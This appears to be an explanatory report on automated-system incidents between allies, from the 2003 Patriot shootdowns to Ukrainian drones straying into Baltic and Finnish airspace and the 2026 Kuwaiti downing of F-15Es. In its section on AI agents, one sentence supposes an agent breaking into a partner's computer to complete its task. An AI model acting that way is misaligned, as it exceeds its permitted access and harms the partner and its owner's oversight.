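# When one partner's AI or automated system fails: incidents that strain alliances and cooperation

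## What counts as an AI incident between partners

A partner incident is an event in which one party's automated system harms a partner or oversteps what the two had agreed. On 18 October 2026, a Ukrainian drone, probably bound for a military target in Russia, strayed into Lithuania, which supports Ukraine in the war. It crashed in Pasvalys district and damaged a moving car, but the person inside was unhurt. Ukraine apologised the same day, said Russian electronic warfare might have diverted the drone, and offered to share what it knew, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (2026).

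The parties do not have to be states. Intelligence agencies pool intercepted communications, firms trade in the same market, and companies and institutes test AI systems together. In each case, one party's machines act on data, a market or a test that the others share.

Under the standard definition, in the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An incident between partners requires that the system's owner and the affected party be cooperating, but the term also covers older automated systems that contain no AI in the modern sense and oversteps that injure nobody, such as a computer passing on records its owner had promised to withhold.

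Friendly fire counts as an incident between partners only when one partner's forces hit another's. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, which left Kuwait with something to explain to the United States. The downing of an American F-16 by another American aircraft near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 was not a partner incident, because the United States owned both aircraft. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon now files both kinds of incident under a single label, "Incorrect Targeting".

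### How it differs from an incident between rivals

One missile was taken for both kinds of incident within a day. On 15 November 2022, during a Russian bombardment of Ukraine, it landed in Przewodów, a Polish village about six kilometres from the Ukrainian border, and killed two men. For several hours NATO governments had to consider the possibility that Russia had fired it, in which case nearly everything would have depended on intent. As Anderson and Wittes (2022) explain in *What If the Przewodów Tragedy Had Been Caused by a Russian Missile?*, international law permits a state to respond with military force only to an armed attack or the imminent threat of one, and an armed attack is generally understood to be a deliberate or highly reckless act.

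By the next morning NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, had said that the missile most likely came from Ukraine's own air defences. This did not change the damage, but it ended discussion of intent almost immediately. Stoltenberg said "this is not Ukraine's fault" and held Russia responsible, because Ukraine had been trying to stop a Russian bombardment. Compensation was harder to settle. Anderson and Wittes noted that even an accidental strike violates sovereignty, so the state that carried it out normally owes full reparations and assurances that it will not happen again. They added that Ukraine might plead self-defence and that Poland was free to waive its claims.

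Poland and Ukraine went on to quarrel about candour. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said he trusted his commanders' report that the missile was not Ukrainian, and asked for a place in a joint investigation, "especially since we are all partners", according to his office. Polish law allowed Ukrainian investigators to look at the site but not to carry out procedural work there, the Kyiv Independent reported, citing Polish press sources. In 2023 Polish investigators concluded that Ukraine had launched two S-300 interceptors. One hit its target, while the other flew into Poland by accident, and its self-destruct mechanism failed for a reason they could not establish. The Kyiv Independent's *Polish government confirms Ukrainian air defense missile fell on Polish soil* also reported a Polish minister's complaint that Ukraine had not cooperated, although Polish prosecutors were helping Ukraine investigate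 Russian war crimes. The prosecutors later suspended the case, citing "the lack of any cooperation from Ukraine", according to Amru's *The investigation into the fall of the rocket in Pshevodovo was suspended*.

The machine played a small part in this incident, since people decided to launch and a simple safety device failed. Yet the dispute followed a recurring pattern, in which partners usually accept that the act was unintended and then argue about whether the machine's owner was competent and told the truth, who should have had control, and who bears the cost.

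Within eight days, Romania had one accident involving a rival's drone and another involving a partner's. On 29 May 2026, a Russian attack drone hit an apartment block in Galați and injured two people. McGrath and Ghirda's *Maritime drone being used in Ukraine war explodes at Romanian port* reports that on 5 June a Ukrainian sea drone exploded in the port of Constanța and three more exploded outside it, hurting no one. Romania's president thought that Ukrainian air defences had probably knocked the Russian drone off course, so neither event looked like an attack on Romania. Russia's president refused responsibility and suggested that the Galați drone might have been Ukrainian, while Ukraine acknowledged its drone the same day and blamed Russian jamming.

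No state accused Russia of an unlawful use of force over Galați either, according to Just Security's *Drones Over Europe*, a legal analysis of these events. Officials spoke of recklessness and airspace violations, so these cases don't show that governments excuse friends and accuse rivals of aggression. The article also cautions that a state may keep silent to preserve an alliance, which makes a lack of public complaint weak evidence that the injured partner is satisfied.

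In an experiment reported in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) gave crisis scenarios to American national security experts. The experts thought retaliation was more deserved when a rival's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed American troops than when the accident involved only human operators. The weapon belonged to a rival, so the result may not apply to an ally's AI. The Carnegie Endowment's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Disrupt Alliances* (2017) predicted that AI would cause trouble between allies too. It argued that publics make allowances for human error but are uneasy about mistakes by machines, and that allies would hesitate to join a war in which they might be blamed for weapons they did not control. The cases since then are a better guide than this forecast.

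### Competence trust and integrity trust

These disputes put two kinds of trust in a partner at risk. Competence trust is the belief that the partner can do what it promised, and integrity trust is the belief that it means to keep its promises. The distinction comes from research on organisations, and it matters because people draw very different conclusions from a single failure of competence and a single failure of integrity.

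Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, explain the asymmetry through what people assume about ability and character. People assume that a skilled person can perform well or badly, depending on effort and circumstances, while an unskilled person can only perform badly. They therefore treat one success as good evidence of skill and give little weight to one failure. They also assume that an honest person will not cheat in any situation, whereas a dishonest person will behave well whenever it is useful or someone is watching. A single dishonest act therefore seems conclusive, while a single honest act is weak evidence of honesty. For example, a player who hits one home run is still seen as a home run hitter after striking out, but a person who steals once is seen as an embezzler for years.

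Their two experiments compared an apology with a flat denial. Trust recovered better when the accused party apologised for a failure of competence but denied a failure of integrity. An apology also worked better if evidence of guilt later emerged, and a denial worked better if evidence of innocence did. The participants had little or no history together, unlike NATO members or agencies that have shared intelligence for decades. Because a long history might either reduce or increase the damage to trust, the findings are best treated as a source of hypotheses about states.

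Still, it is fairly clear that if partners forgive incompetence more readily than bad faith, the owner of a system has a reason to describe every overstep as a technical fault, which gives its partner reason to doubt that description. Three circumstances turn that doubt into a real question about integrity.

The most common factor is repetition. The drone in Pasvalys was far from the last. On the night before 11 November 2026, at least four more strayed into the Baltic states during Ukrainian strikes on Russia, and NATO scrambled jets (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). After enough of these incidents, the owner knows the risk, and each new launch is a decision to impose it on a neighbour. A Just Security article discusses the legal question of whether Ukraine uses force against the Baltic states whenever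 it launches drones that it knows Russia may redirect. It tentatively concludes that Ukraine does not, partly because Russia's interference comes between the launch and the incursion. The number of strays is also a poor measure of competence without the number of flights that went as planned, which the injured partner seldom has.

Concealment does more damage, though it is hard to tell from honest error. If the Polish findings on Przewodów are right, Ukraine's denial was false, but Zelenskyy may still have believed it, since he was relying on his air force for information. Warsaw could not easily have told the difference, which is one reason access to the owner's records matters so much in these cases.

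An error also easily arouses suspicion when it happens to benefit the system's owner, because it then resembles what Fuoli et al. describe as the typical breach of integrity, a deliberate abuse of trust for personal gain. For example, an intelligence system that collects more of an ally's communications than the ally agreed to gives its owner more intelligence and less reason to look for the fault. Stray drones, by contrast, bring Ukraine nothing, and Zelenskyy has said that Russia hopes to use them to spoil Ukraine's relations with the Baltic states and Finland, as European Pravda's *Зеленський* (2026) reported. This probably helps to explain why those neighbours have continued to treat the strays as accidents.

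### Four ways to exceed what a partner expected

A system can go wrong in many ways, but what the partner experiences usually falls under one of four headings.

The system may act on the wrong target. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Iraq shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the battery's computer misidentified the jet as an incoming missile. The system may also act in the wrong territory, as when a Ukrainian drone struck an empty fuel depot in Latvia in May 2026. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian official blamed spoofing, in which false signals cause a navigation receiver to compute the wrong position.

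Between intelligence agencies, an incident can occur when a system collects or shares information that their agreement excludes. For example, a filter may fail to mask the identities of a country's own citizens before records go to its allies. Such a failure causes no physical damage, and the injured party may not find out for years.

Wrong scale is the least obvious of the four. Each action is permitted, but the system takes too many of them. For example, a trading program that is allowed to send orders to an exchange might send vastly more than anyone intended. Partners seldom write a numerical limit into their agreements, so they may disagree afterwards about whether one existed.

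These headings describe outcomes, and one outcome can have several causes. A Just Security article sorts "unintended engagements" between states by cause. A state may misidentify what it fires at, or hit the right target and cause damage elsewhere. Its surveillance drone may crash, or an opponent's electronic defences may interfere. In the last case, the state never intended the act, as when an AI-enabled system operates in circumstances its users had not foreseen. The cause matters to a partner because it affects who is to blame. A Ukrainian drone can land in a Latvian field because Russia spoofed it or because its compass was badly built, but only the compass is clearly Ukraine's responsibility to fix.

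### From fixed rules to AI agents

Many of the best-documented incidents between partners involve machines that nobody would now call intelligent. Automated and AI systems range from rule-based automation, which carries out instructions that people wrote in advance, to autonomous AI agents, which receive a goal and work out the steps for themselves. Systems that recommend an action for a person to approve fall in between. The self-destruct mechanism on an S-300 and an ordinary trading program are both examples of rule-based automation.

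A system in the middle of the range can change position. Patriot batteries, for example, have both an automatic and a manual mode. Even when a system waits for human approval, the operator may approve without checking its recommendation. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts a second fatal Patriot incident in Iraq, in which the battery misidentified an American Navy jet as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. The operator agreed "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", according to a later study. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the US Army's inquiries into the 2003 shootdowns, concluded that people are very poor at monitoring an automated system and stepping in when it errs.

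That weakness is one reason to treat older systems as evidence about AI, since operators have even less reason to doubt a more capable machine. Another is that both older systems and AI fail when conditions differ from what their makers expected. The army sent its Patriots to Iraq prepared for heavy missile attack, but the sky was full of friendly aircraft. Machine-learning systems have a similar problem because their training data can never cover everything that happens on a battlefield. The injured partner is also in much the same position as before. It did not build the system, usually cannot inspect it, and depends on the owner to explain what happened.

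The comparison is weaker when it comes to explaining the failure. Engineers can often trace a fault in a rule-based system to a particular setting or line of code, correct it, and show the partner the correction. They may be unable to say why a learned system erred, which gives the partner less reason to trust a promise that the error will not recur. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) also points out that AI systems can be functionally intentional, meaning that they pursue an objective, whether or not they are conscious. An agent that breaks into a partner's computer to carry out its task has done something closer to a deliberate act than a drone that ends up in Latvia with a jammed receiver, though the agent's owner neither ordered nor foresaw the break-in. The owner's usual defence, that it was an accident, fits such a case poorly.

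### Five questions for each case

Five questions make it possible to compare a missile battery with a trading program or an AI agent:

1. What had the partner been told about the system beforehand?
2. What did the machine itself do, and what did people do?
3. Who detected the failure?
4. How soon did the partner learn of it?
5. What did cooperation look like afterwards?

The first question establishes what counts as an overstep, since a partner that accepted a risk has less reason to complain when it materialises. The second keeps human decisions from being blamed on the machine. Detection and delay show how candid the partners were. In Pasvalys the injured country had to find the drone itself, and its alerts went out late while the military worked out whether the threat was real. At Constanța the owner knew first. Ukraine later confirmed to Romania that it had lost control of four sea drones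 the day before the explosion (Popescu, 2026, *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones*). Its navy said that it had passed the necessary information to the Romanian naval authorities (Popescu, 2026, *Constanța drone explosion*). Romanian forces had already sealed off the area when the drone in the port exploded at about 10:30 a.m.

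## Allied aircraft shot at by partners, from Iraq in 2003 to Kuwait in 2026

In March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry in enough detail to follow the failure step by step.

Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks targets by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. Its computer automatically classifies whatever the radar detects, using fixed rules. That night, the computer classified the target and soldiers decided to fire.

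### The loss of Tornado ZG710

The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They lacked the fuller picture of the airspace that better-connected units had. Their main job was to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, later explained that Patriots had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. Their crews could, however, defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

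Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March on the RAF's clock), its pilot had just begun the descent towards Ali Al Salem air base and was a little below 18,000 feet. He was following the published procedures for the speed and height of returning aircraft. Those procedures did not account for the Patriot batteries' positions or the range of their missiles.

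The aircraft carried an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a radio set that answers a coded challenge to show that an aircraft is friendly. A correct answer is good evidence of a friend, but silence may come from an enemy, a broken set or mismatched codes. Groundcrew had checked the Tornado's encrypted mode, known as Mode 4, before the engines started and found it working. A British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft logged no fault either. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any challenge during the mission. It thought the most likely cause was a power supply failure, since some such failures might not show up in the cockpit. It concluded that the navigator had not switched the set off, either by accident or deliberately. Aircrews had a procedure for returning without a working IFF, but this crew did not know that theirs had failed.

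The Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they were based on the many types available around the world, and a Tornado descending towards the base met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

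The crew now saw a symbol on their screen that meant an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They challenged it and got no answer. Their equipment for Mode 4 was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Board suspected that the battery's poor communications had made the codes hard to obtain, and it counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. It is unclear how much they would have helped, because if the Tornado's whole IFF set had lost power, it presumably would not have answered a Mode 1 challenge either.

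The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their rules of engagement, the orders on when a unit may fire, allowed them to shoot in self-defence. The US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time teaching them to recognise false alarms. They fired, and their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly. According to the Board, if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But they could not have known this, and waiting would have been a poor choice if a real missile had been approaching.

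The Board found that the Patriot crew had complied with their rules of engagement, but that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. The Patriot's computer also worked as programmed. The only machine that clearly malfunctioned was the Tornado's IFF set. The Board listed eight contributory factors. Five concerned the American battery, and one concerned the Tornado's IFF. The other two were the routing of aircraft through the shared airspace and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

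### The second shootdown and automation bias

On 2 April 2003, less than two weeks after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the pilot who died as Lieutenant Nathan White. Fox News reported that during the same weeks a Patriot also mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot responded by bombing the radar. Neither incident involved a partner, but both show that the Patriot's trouble with friendly aircraft had little to do with the Tornado being British.

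Both shootdowns are standard examples of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends without seeking other information or giving it proper weight. The label fits the Navy case better, because the operator had other information and did not scrutinise it. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado had very little other information and one minute to act. It seems odd to call their decision biased when they relied on the system as the army had taught them.

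The Defense Science Board treated this reliance as a matter of design. Its task force found that the Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators learned to trust the software, which would make sense under a heavy missile attack. It recommended more operator involvement and control, and recognised that this would require different software, displays and training. Telling operators to be more sceptical would have achieved little by itself, because they need time and a second source of information to question the software, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had neither.

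The task force concluded that the Patriots in Iraq had too much autonomy, and SpaceNews emphasised that finding. But the task force put two other problems first, and both extended well beyond Patriot. The first was that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was "puzzled as to why this deficiency never garners enough resolve" for a proper repair. The second was that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships lacked the communication links to combine their tracks of the same target, so a battery could be "very much alone". The task force warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, so its summary is better evidence of weaknesses across the air defence network than of how much each one contributed to a particular death.

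### The base-rate problem

Even a very reliable system will make some mistakes if it gets enough opportunities. The task force reported about 41,000 coalition sorties (single flights by single aircraft) over 30 days. In the same period, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,500 friendly flights for each hostile missile, which the task force rounded to "4,000-to-1".

If Patriots wrongly engaged one in every 10,000 friendly sorties, an army that tested the system on a few hundred friendly aircraft would probably never see the error. Over the campaign's 41,000 sorties, however, the expected number of friendly aircraft engaged would be about four. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting through the month without one would be under 2 per cent.

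The same figures show how often a Patriot that fires is firing at a friend. Let *F* be the number of friendly sorties, *f* the chance of a false engagement on each, *H* the number of hostile missiles and *h* the proportion of them that Patriots engage. Then:

friendly share of all targets engaged = (*F* × *f*) ÷ (*F* × *f* + *H* × *h*)

With *F* = 41,000, *f* = 1/10,000, *H* = 9 and *h* = 1, the share is 4.1 ÷ 13.1, or 31 per cent. Other values of *f* give the following results.

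| False engagements per friendly sortie | Friendly aircraft engaged | Friendly share of all targets engaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 (the actual record) | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 450,000 | 0.09 | 1% |

Patriots actually engaged two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties. By that measure, they left 99.995 per cent of friendly flights alone, yet two of the eleven targets in these figures were friendly aircraft. Reducing that share to one in a hundred would have required a false-engagement rate about twenty times lower.

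The alarm that led to the Tornado being shot down was probably even less likely to be correct. The nine missiles were all ballistic, and the task force's summary mentions no Iraqi attack with an anti-radiation missile. If there were none, every anti-radiation missile alarm in the war was false, however good the radar was.

Sorties are a crude unit for this calculation, because some aircraft never came near a Patriot while others passed several. With about 60 batteries deployed, the task force thought there could be millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even very unlikely failures could kill someone. The errors are also not really independent, because a dead IFF puts an aircraft in danger from every battery it passes, and a battery without the right codes endangers every passing aircraft. The calculation therefore gives a reasonable idea of the average but is little help in predicting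 when a failure will happen.

It does explain why a setting that works in one war can be dangerous in another. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, the same rate of one false engagement in 10,000 sorties would still have meant losing about four friendly aircraft, but fewer than one in 200 targets would have been friendly. The army had prepared for roughly that kind of war, in which a crew told to trust the screen would nearly always have been right to do so.

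Better sensors are not the only way to protect friendly aircraft. The task force also proposed safe return corridors, which reduce the number of friendly aircraft that a battery has to judge. The tighter criteria that the RAF Board wanted would have made a false alarm less likely for each aircraft, but the battery might have missed an unusual weapon. That risk would have fallen mainly on the battery and the troops it protected, while the broad criteria put aircrews at risk, including those of an ally that had not written the criteria.

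### How Britain and the United States handled it

Britain and the United States ran separate investigations in parallel and shared information openly. The RAF Board had the Tornado's data recorder and wreckage, as well as witness statements from American and British personnel. It noted that it could not have built so accurate a picture without the US Army's help. After Przewodów, by contrast, Poland's investigators complained of a lack of help from Ukraine. Britain could check the American explanation against its own evidence, which is probably why the British account records no quarrel over candour like the one that followed Przewodów. The loss raised doubts about competence on both sides, but the Ministry of Defence's summary does not suggest that the Americans acted in bad faith, though a government writing about its closest ally during a joint occupation had good reason to be polite.

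Publication took longer. The British summary appeared in May 2004, fourteen months after the shootdown, and described the faults in Britain's own equipment and instructions as well as the American faults. The US task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004. The Pentagon classified its full report and released a short summary in January 2005.

In Britain, the commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, because a test on the ground had failed to reveal the problem. He also wanted engineers to modify the Tornado so that the cockpit warning would come on for every kind of IFF failure. The Board asked for closer coordination between airspace planners and the people who ran operations in that airspace. By May 2004, according to the Ministry of Defence, the RAF was putting these recommendations into effect.

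The Board could not order changes to an American weapon. It recommended that the US investigators receive its full report and that British liaison officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), the American headquarters for the Middle East, follow up on the US response. This arrangement was modest, but it gave Britain a specific group of people responsible for continuing to ask about that response.

On the American side, the task force recommended larger changes that would take longer. It wanted the Pentagon to find and fix the fault in Mode 4, improve the links between air defence systems, and give operators more control over major actions. Some of these changes were to come as the Pentagon gradually converted the Patriot into a newer system, which it then expected to finish around 2015. After the summary came out, SpaceNews reported that the Pentagon had more to do to limit the risk.

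### The Hessen and an unclaimed drone

In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen fired on an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, although its crew had more time and better communications than the Patriot crew. The ship had just joined a European Union mission in the Red Sea to protect merchant ships from missiles and drones launched by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. On the evening of 26 February the crew detected the drone, could not identify it, and fired two missiles at it. Both missed and fell into the sea, reportedly because of a technical defect.

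According to the German defence ministry, the crew had first asked partner forces in the area whether the drone was theirs, and none had claimed it. German press reports said this was because the Reaper belonged to a separate American counterterrorism operation and was not sending an identification signal. If so, the German crew handled the missing signal as critics of the Patriot crew would have liked, by treating it as inconclusive and asking partner forces. They got the wrong answer because those forces did not know about every American aircraft in the area.

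A human decided to fire, and another part of the armed forces operating the drone had the information that could have prevented it, so it would be a stretch to blame the ship's automation. The missiles' failure is what reflects worst on German equipment, but it saved the drone. It also made the incident easy to forgive, since nobody was aboard the drone and it wasn't shot down. The ministry acknowledged the incident within two days, and no public quarrel seems to have followed.

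The United States made the same mistake in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American F/A-18s and destroyed one. Task & Purpose recalled the incident when the next case arose.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, in the first days of the American and Israeli war against Iran, three US F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. The Kuwaiti military first said that several US warplanes had crashed and that their crews were alive. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) then reported that the jets "were mistakenly shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses" during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

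Air Data News pointed out that CENTCOM had not specified whether the fire came from the ground or from another aircraft, although many people took "air defenses" to mean missile batteries on the ground. Within two days the Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, attributed all three losses to a single Kuwaiti F/A-18. An American official told the newspaper that its pilot had launched three missiles, and a second official said that this happened soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. CENTCOM declined to comment during the investigation, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026).

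The visible evidence fits the newer account fairly well. One video shows an F-15E flying straight and level until a rather small explosion hits it. The Aviationist reasoned that a radar-guided missile would have set off the jet's warning receiver and prompted the crew to evade. The F-15E has no sensor to warn of an approaching heat-seeking missile. The heat-seeking Sidewinder that an F/A-18 can carry also has a warhead of only about 9 kilograms, less than half the weight of the warheads on its radar-guided alternatives. TWZ, a defence news site, also thought the damage to one of the jets was consistent with an air-to-air attack, though it could not independently confirm the report. The evidence does not show which pilot fired or why.

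In June, three men whom Iranian state television presented as pilots said they had bombed a US Army camp in Kuwait from two low-flying F-5 jets, and that the raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the American jets. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reported the claim for the defence publisher Janes and noted that the story of a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 remained uncorroborated. Iran gains from taking credit for the loss of three American jets, but a raid of some kind is plausible because CENTCOM itself had mentioned Iranian aircraft in its March statement.

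The latest official finding is still the one from March. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists three F-15Es destroyed by friendly fire over Kuwait, citing CENTCOM's original report, but does not name a shooter. The service relies on open sources and cannot see classified damage assessments, as Air Force Times noted, so its list shows what the government has published, not what investigators know. In September, Valduga (2026) wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that public information had not fully explained how the Kuwaitis misidentified the jets.

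The United States can announce a cause faster when no ally is involved. CENTCOM announced the preliminary cause within two days of the loss of the F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz in December 2026, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The difference in speed may reflect consideration for Kuwait, or the fact that much of the evidence about a Kuwaiti pilot or battery belongs to Kuwait. Two cases are too few to distinguish these explanations. CENTCOM did not explain in its first announcement of either case why the shooter mistook the target for an enemy.

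In public, the United States treated Kuwait warmly. The statement announcing the shootdown said that Kuwait had acknowledged it and that CENTCOM was "grateful for the efforts of the Kuwaiti defense forces". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated at a briefing the same day that the cause was under investigation, as *US F-15 Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait, All Pilots Safe* (2026) reported. An open rebuke would have had little purpose, because nobody had died, Kuwait had quickly admitted its part, and it was under attack and hosting American forces. Allied forces also commonly waive claims against each other for such losses, so even the loss of three expensive aircraft need not lead to a dispute over money. At least one of the pilots returned to combat missions, and Iran shot him down in April, according to the Washington Examiner's *F-15 pilot shot down over Iran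 was downed in Kuwait month prior* (2026).

The warmth indicates that Washington did not suspect bad faith. It is weaker evidence of how American commanders judged Kuwaiti competence, because they could discuss that in private, and perhaps did.

### Blaming automation before the facts are known

On 5 March, while the cause was still unknown, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked the losses to a dispute in Washington over fully automated weapons. The article mentioned the report about the F/A-18 but said the "general consensus" was that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible. It acknowledged that the cause might be software error, human error or both, and that the public might never learn which.

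Without evidence about that particular morning, there was little basis for attributing the shootdowns to a Patriot battery rather than a fighter, and none for attributing them to AI. The guess was understandable, because Patriots had shot down allied aircraft in the same region in 2003 and Kuwait operates them, but that precedent shows only that a Patriot can make this kind of mistake. New Lines Magazine itself observed that Kuwait's Patriots are mainly there to stop ballistic missiles, which look very different from an F-15 on military sensors. No public evidence since then has shown that an AI system took part.

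An early mistake about the cause can lead to the wrong fix. If a pilot fired without identifying his target, new Patriot software will not protect the next American crew. Blame also depends on which explanation is accepted. A fault in the Patriot's software would be largely an American problem, because the United States makes the system and supports Kuwait's use of it, while a pilot's failure to follow procedure would be Kuwait's. Each government has an interest in the answer, so outsiders should be wary of explanations that come from only one of them.

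Although a Kuwaiti pilot reportedly fired on the F-15Es, it is also too early to rule out a machine fault. When an F/A-18's radar detects a target, the aircraft's IFF system challenges it automatically. The Aviationist noted that wrong codes or a fault in either aircraft could have made the F-15Es appear unidentified. That alone would not justify firing, because Western air forces normally require a pilot to identify a target by eye when other means fail, and the Kuwaiti pilot presumably knew that Americans were flying nearby. Unlike the drones that allied jets shot down over Estonia in 2026, which had strayed into airspace where they did not belong, the F-15Es were there to fight on Kuwait's side. To decide how much of the error was the pilot's, an investigator would need the IFF records of the aircraft involved, the missile debris, the cockpit recordings and the instructions the pilot had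 received from the ground.

The loss of Tornado ZG710 is a reason to be patient with that work. A quick account might have blamed a crew too quick to fire, an out-of-control computer or a navigator who forgot a switch, but the inquiry rejected or heavily qualified all three explanations. Britain took fourteen months to publish its findings. In early December 2026 the Kuwaiti losses were only nine months old, so the lack of a public explanation was frustrating but not yet a sign that either government was hiding one.

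## Ukrainian drones in Baltic and Finnish airspace, 2026

From March 2026, Ukrainian attack drones heading for targets in north-western Russia repeatedly strayed into Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland. All four belong to NATO and are among Ukraine's firmest supporters. The shootdowns in Iraq and Kuwait were over in minutes, but these errors recurred for months, while the partners were still discussing earlier errors. Russia probably helped cause many of the errors and stood to gain from any quarrel that followed.

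The main targets were oil ports such as Primorsk and Ust-Luga. Russia's Baltic ports handle nearly 40 per cent of its oil and gas exports, according to Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026), which gave Ukraine a strong reason to keep attacking them. The Baltic governments wanted the attacks to succeed, so they had a reason to tolerate some stray drones.

### How a drone loses its way

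A long-range drone can fly without a pilot because its autopilot continually estimates the drone's position and steers it along a planned route. The estimate normally comes from satellite navigation, in which a receiver calculates its position by timing signals from several satellites. Those signals are very faint by the time they arrive, so a transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing).

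A jammed drone can fall back on inertial navigation, in which sensors measure each turn and change of speed and a computer adds these up from the last known position. Small errors also add up. A heading error of five degrees puts the drone about 17 kilometres off its line after 200 kilometres. Ust-Luga is close to the Estonian border, so an error of that size near the end of the flight could put a drone in another country.

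Spoofing is harder to notice because the receiver seems to be working. If a drone is on its planned route but false signals place it 20 kilometres to the east, the autopilot turns west to correct the supposed error. By the time the readings look right, the drone is 20 kilometres west of its route. Latvia and Estonia lie to the west of a drone flying north through this part of Russia. Unless the drone can check its position another way, its own data will show it on course.

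Russia relies heavily on both methods because its conventional air defences are limited compared with the number of drones Ukraine now sends, according to *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, an analysis by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. The flight paths offer some support for this. Estonian World's *Estonia on drone alert after airspace breach* reported that the Estonian military detected fewer than ten foreign drones one night, and that some flew in straight lines while others did not, which suggested Russian countermeasures.

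Little is publicly known about how autonomous these drones are. Finland identified one as an AN-196, a Ukrainian long-range attack drone. Estonia's defence minister has listed route-setting mistakes among the possible causes, which suggests that people plan the flight before launch. Some modern drones also navigate by comparing camera images with stored maps, a method that radio interference cannot disrupt, but there is no public evidence that the stray drones did this or that a learned system determined where any of them went. They are best treated as rule-based automation, in which an autopilot followed its instructions using an incorrect position.

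### From the first crashes to the fall of a government

Stray Ukrainian drones had been rare. The first to enter Estonia crashed there in August 2025. On 23 March 2026, one came down in Lithuania's Varėna district, probably after losing its way during an attack on Primorsk. Lithuanian radar did not detect it. Two days later, one drone crashed in Latvia and another hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia without interrupting the electricity supply. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, noted that all three governments stressed Russia's responsibility more than Ukraine's.

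Lithuania's prime minister confirmed on 24 March that the first drone was Ukrainian, but Kyiv was less forthcoming. Three days later, Ukrainian presidential aide Mykhailo Podolyak said only that investigators should establish the drones' origin and that Russia often staged provocations, according to The Baltic Times' *Ukrainian aide says Baltic drone crashes could be Russian provocations* (2026). But Ukraine formally apologised after two drones came down in Finland on 29 March, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026). By 1 April, Kyiv had expressed regret over the incidents in the region, Via Baltica reported.

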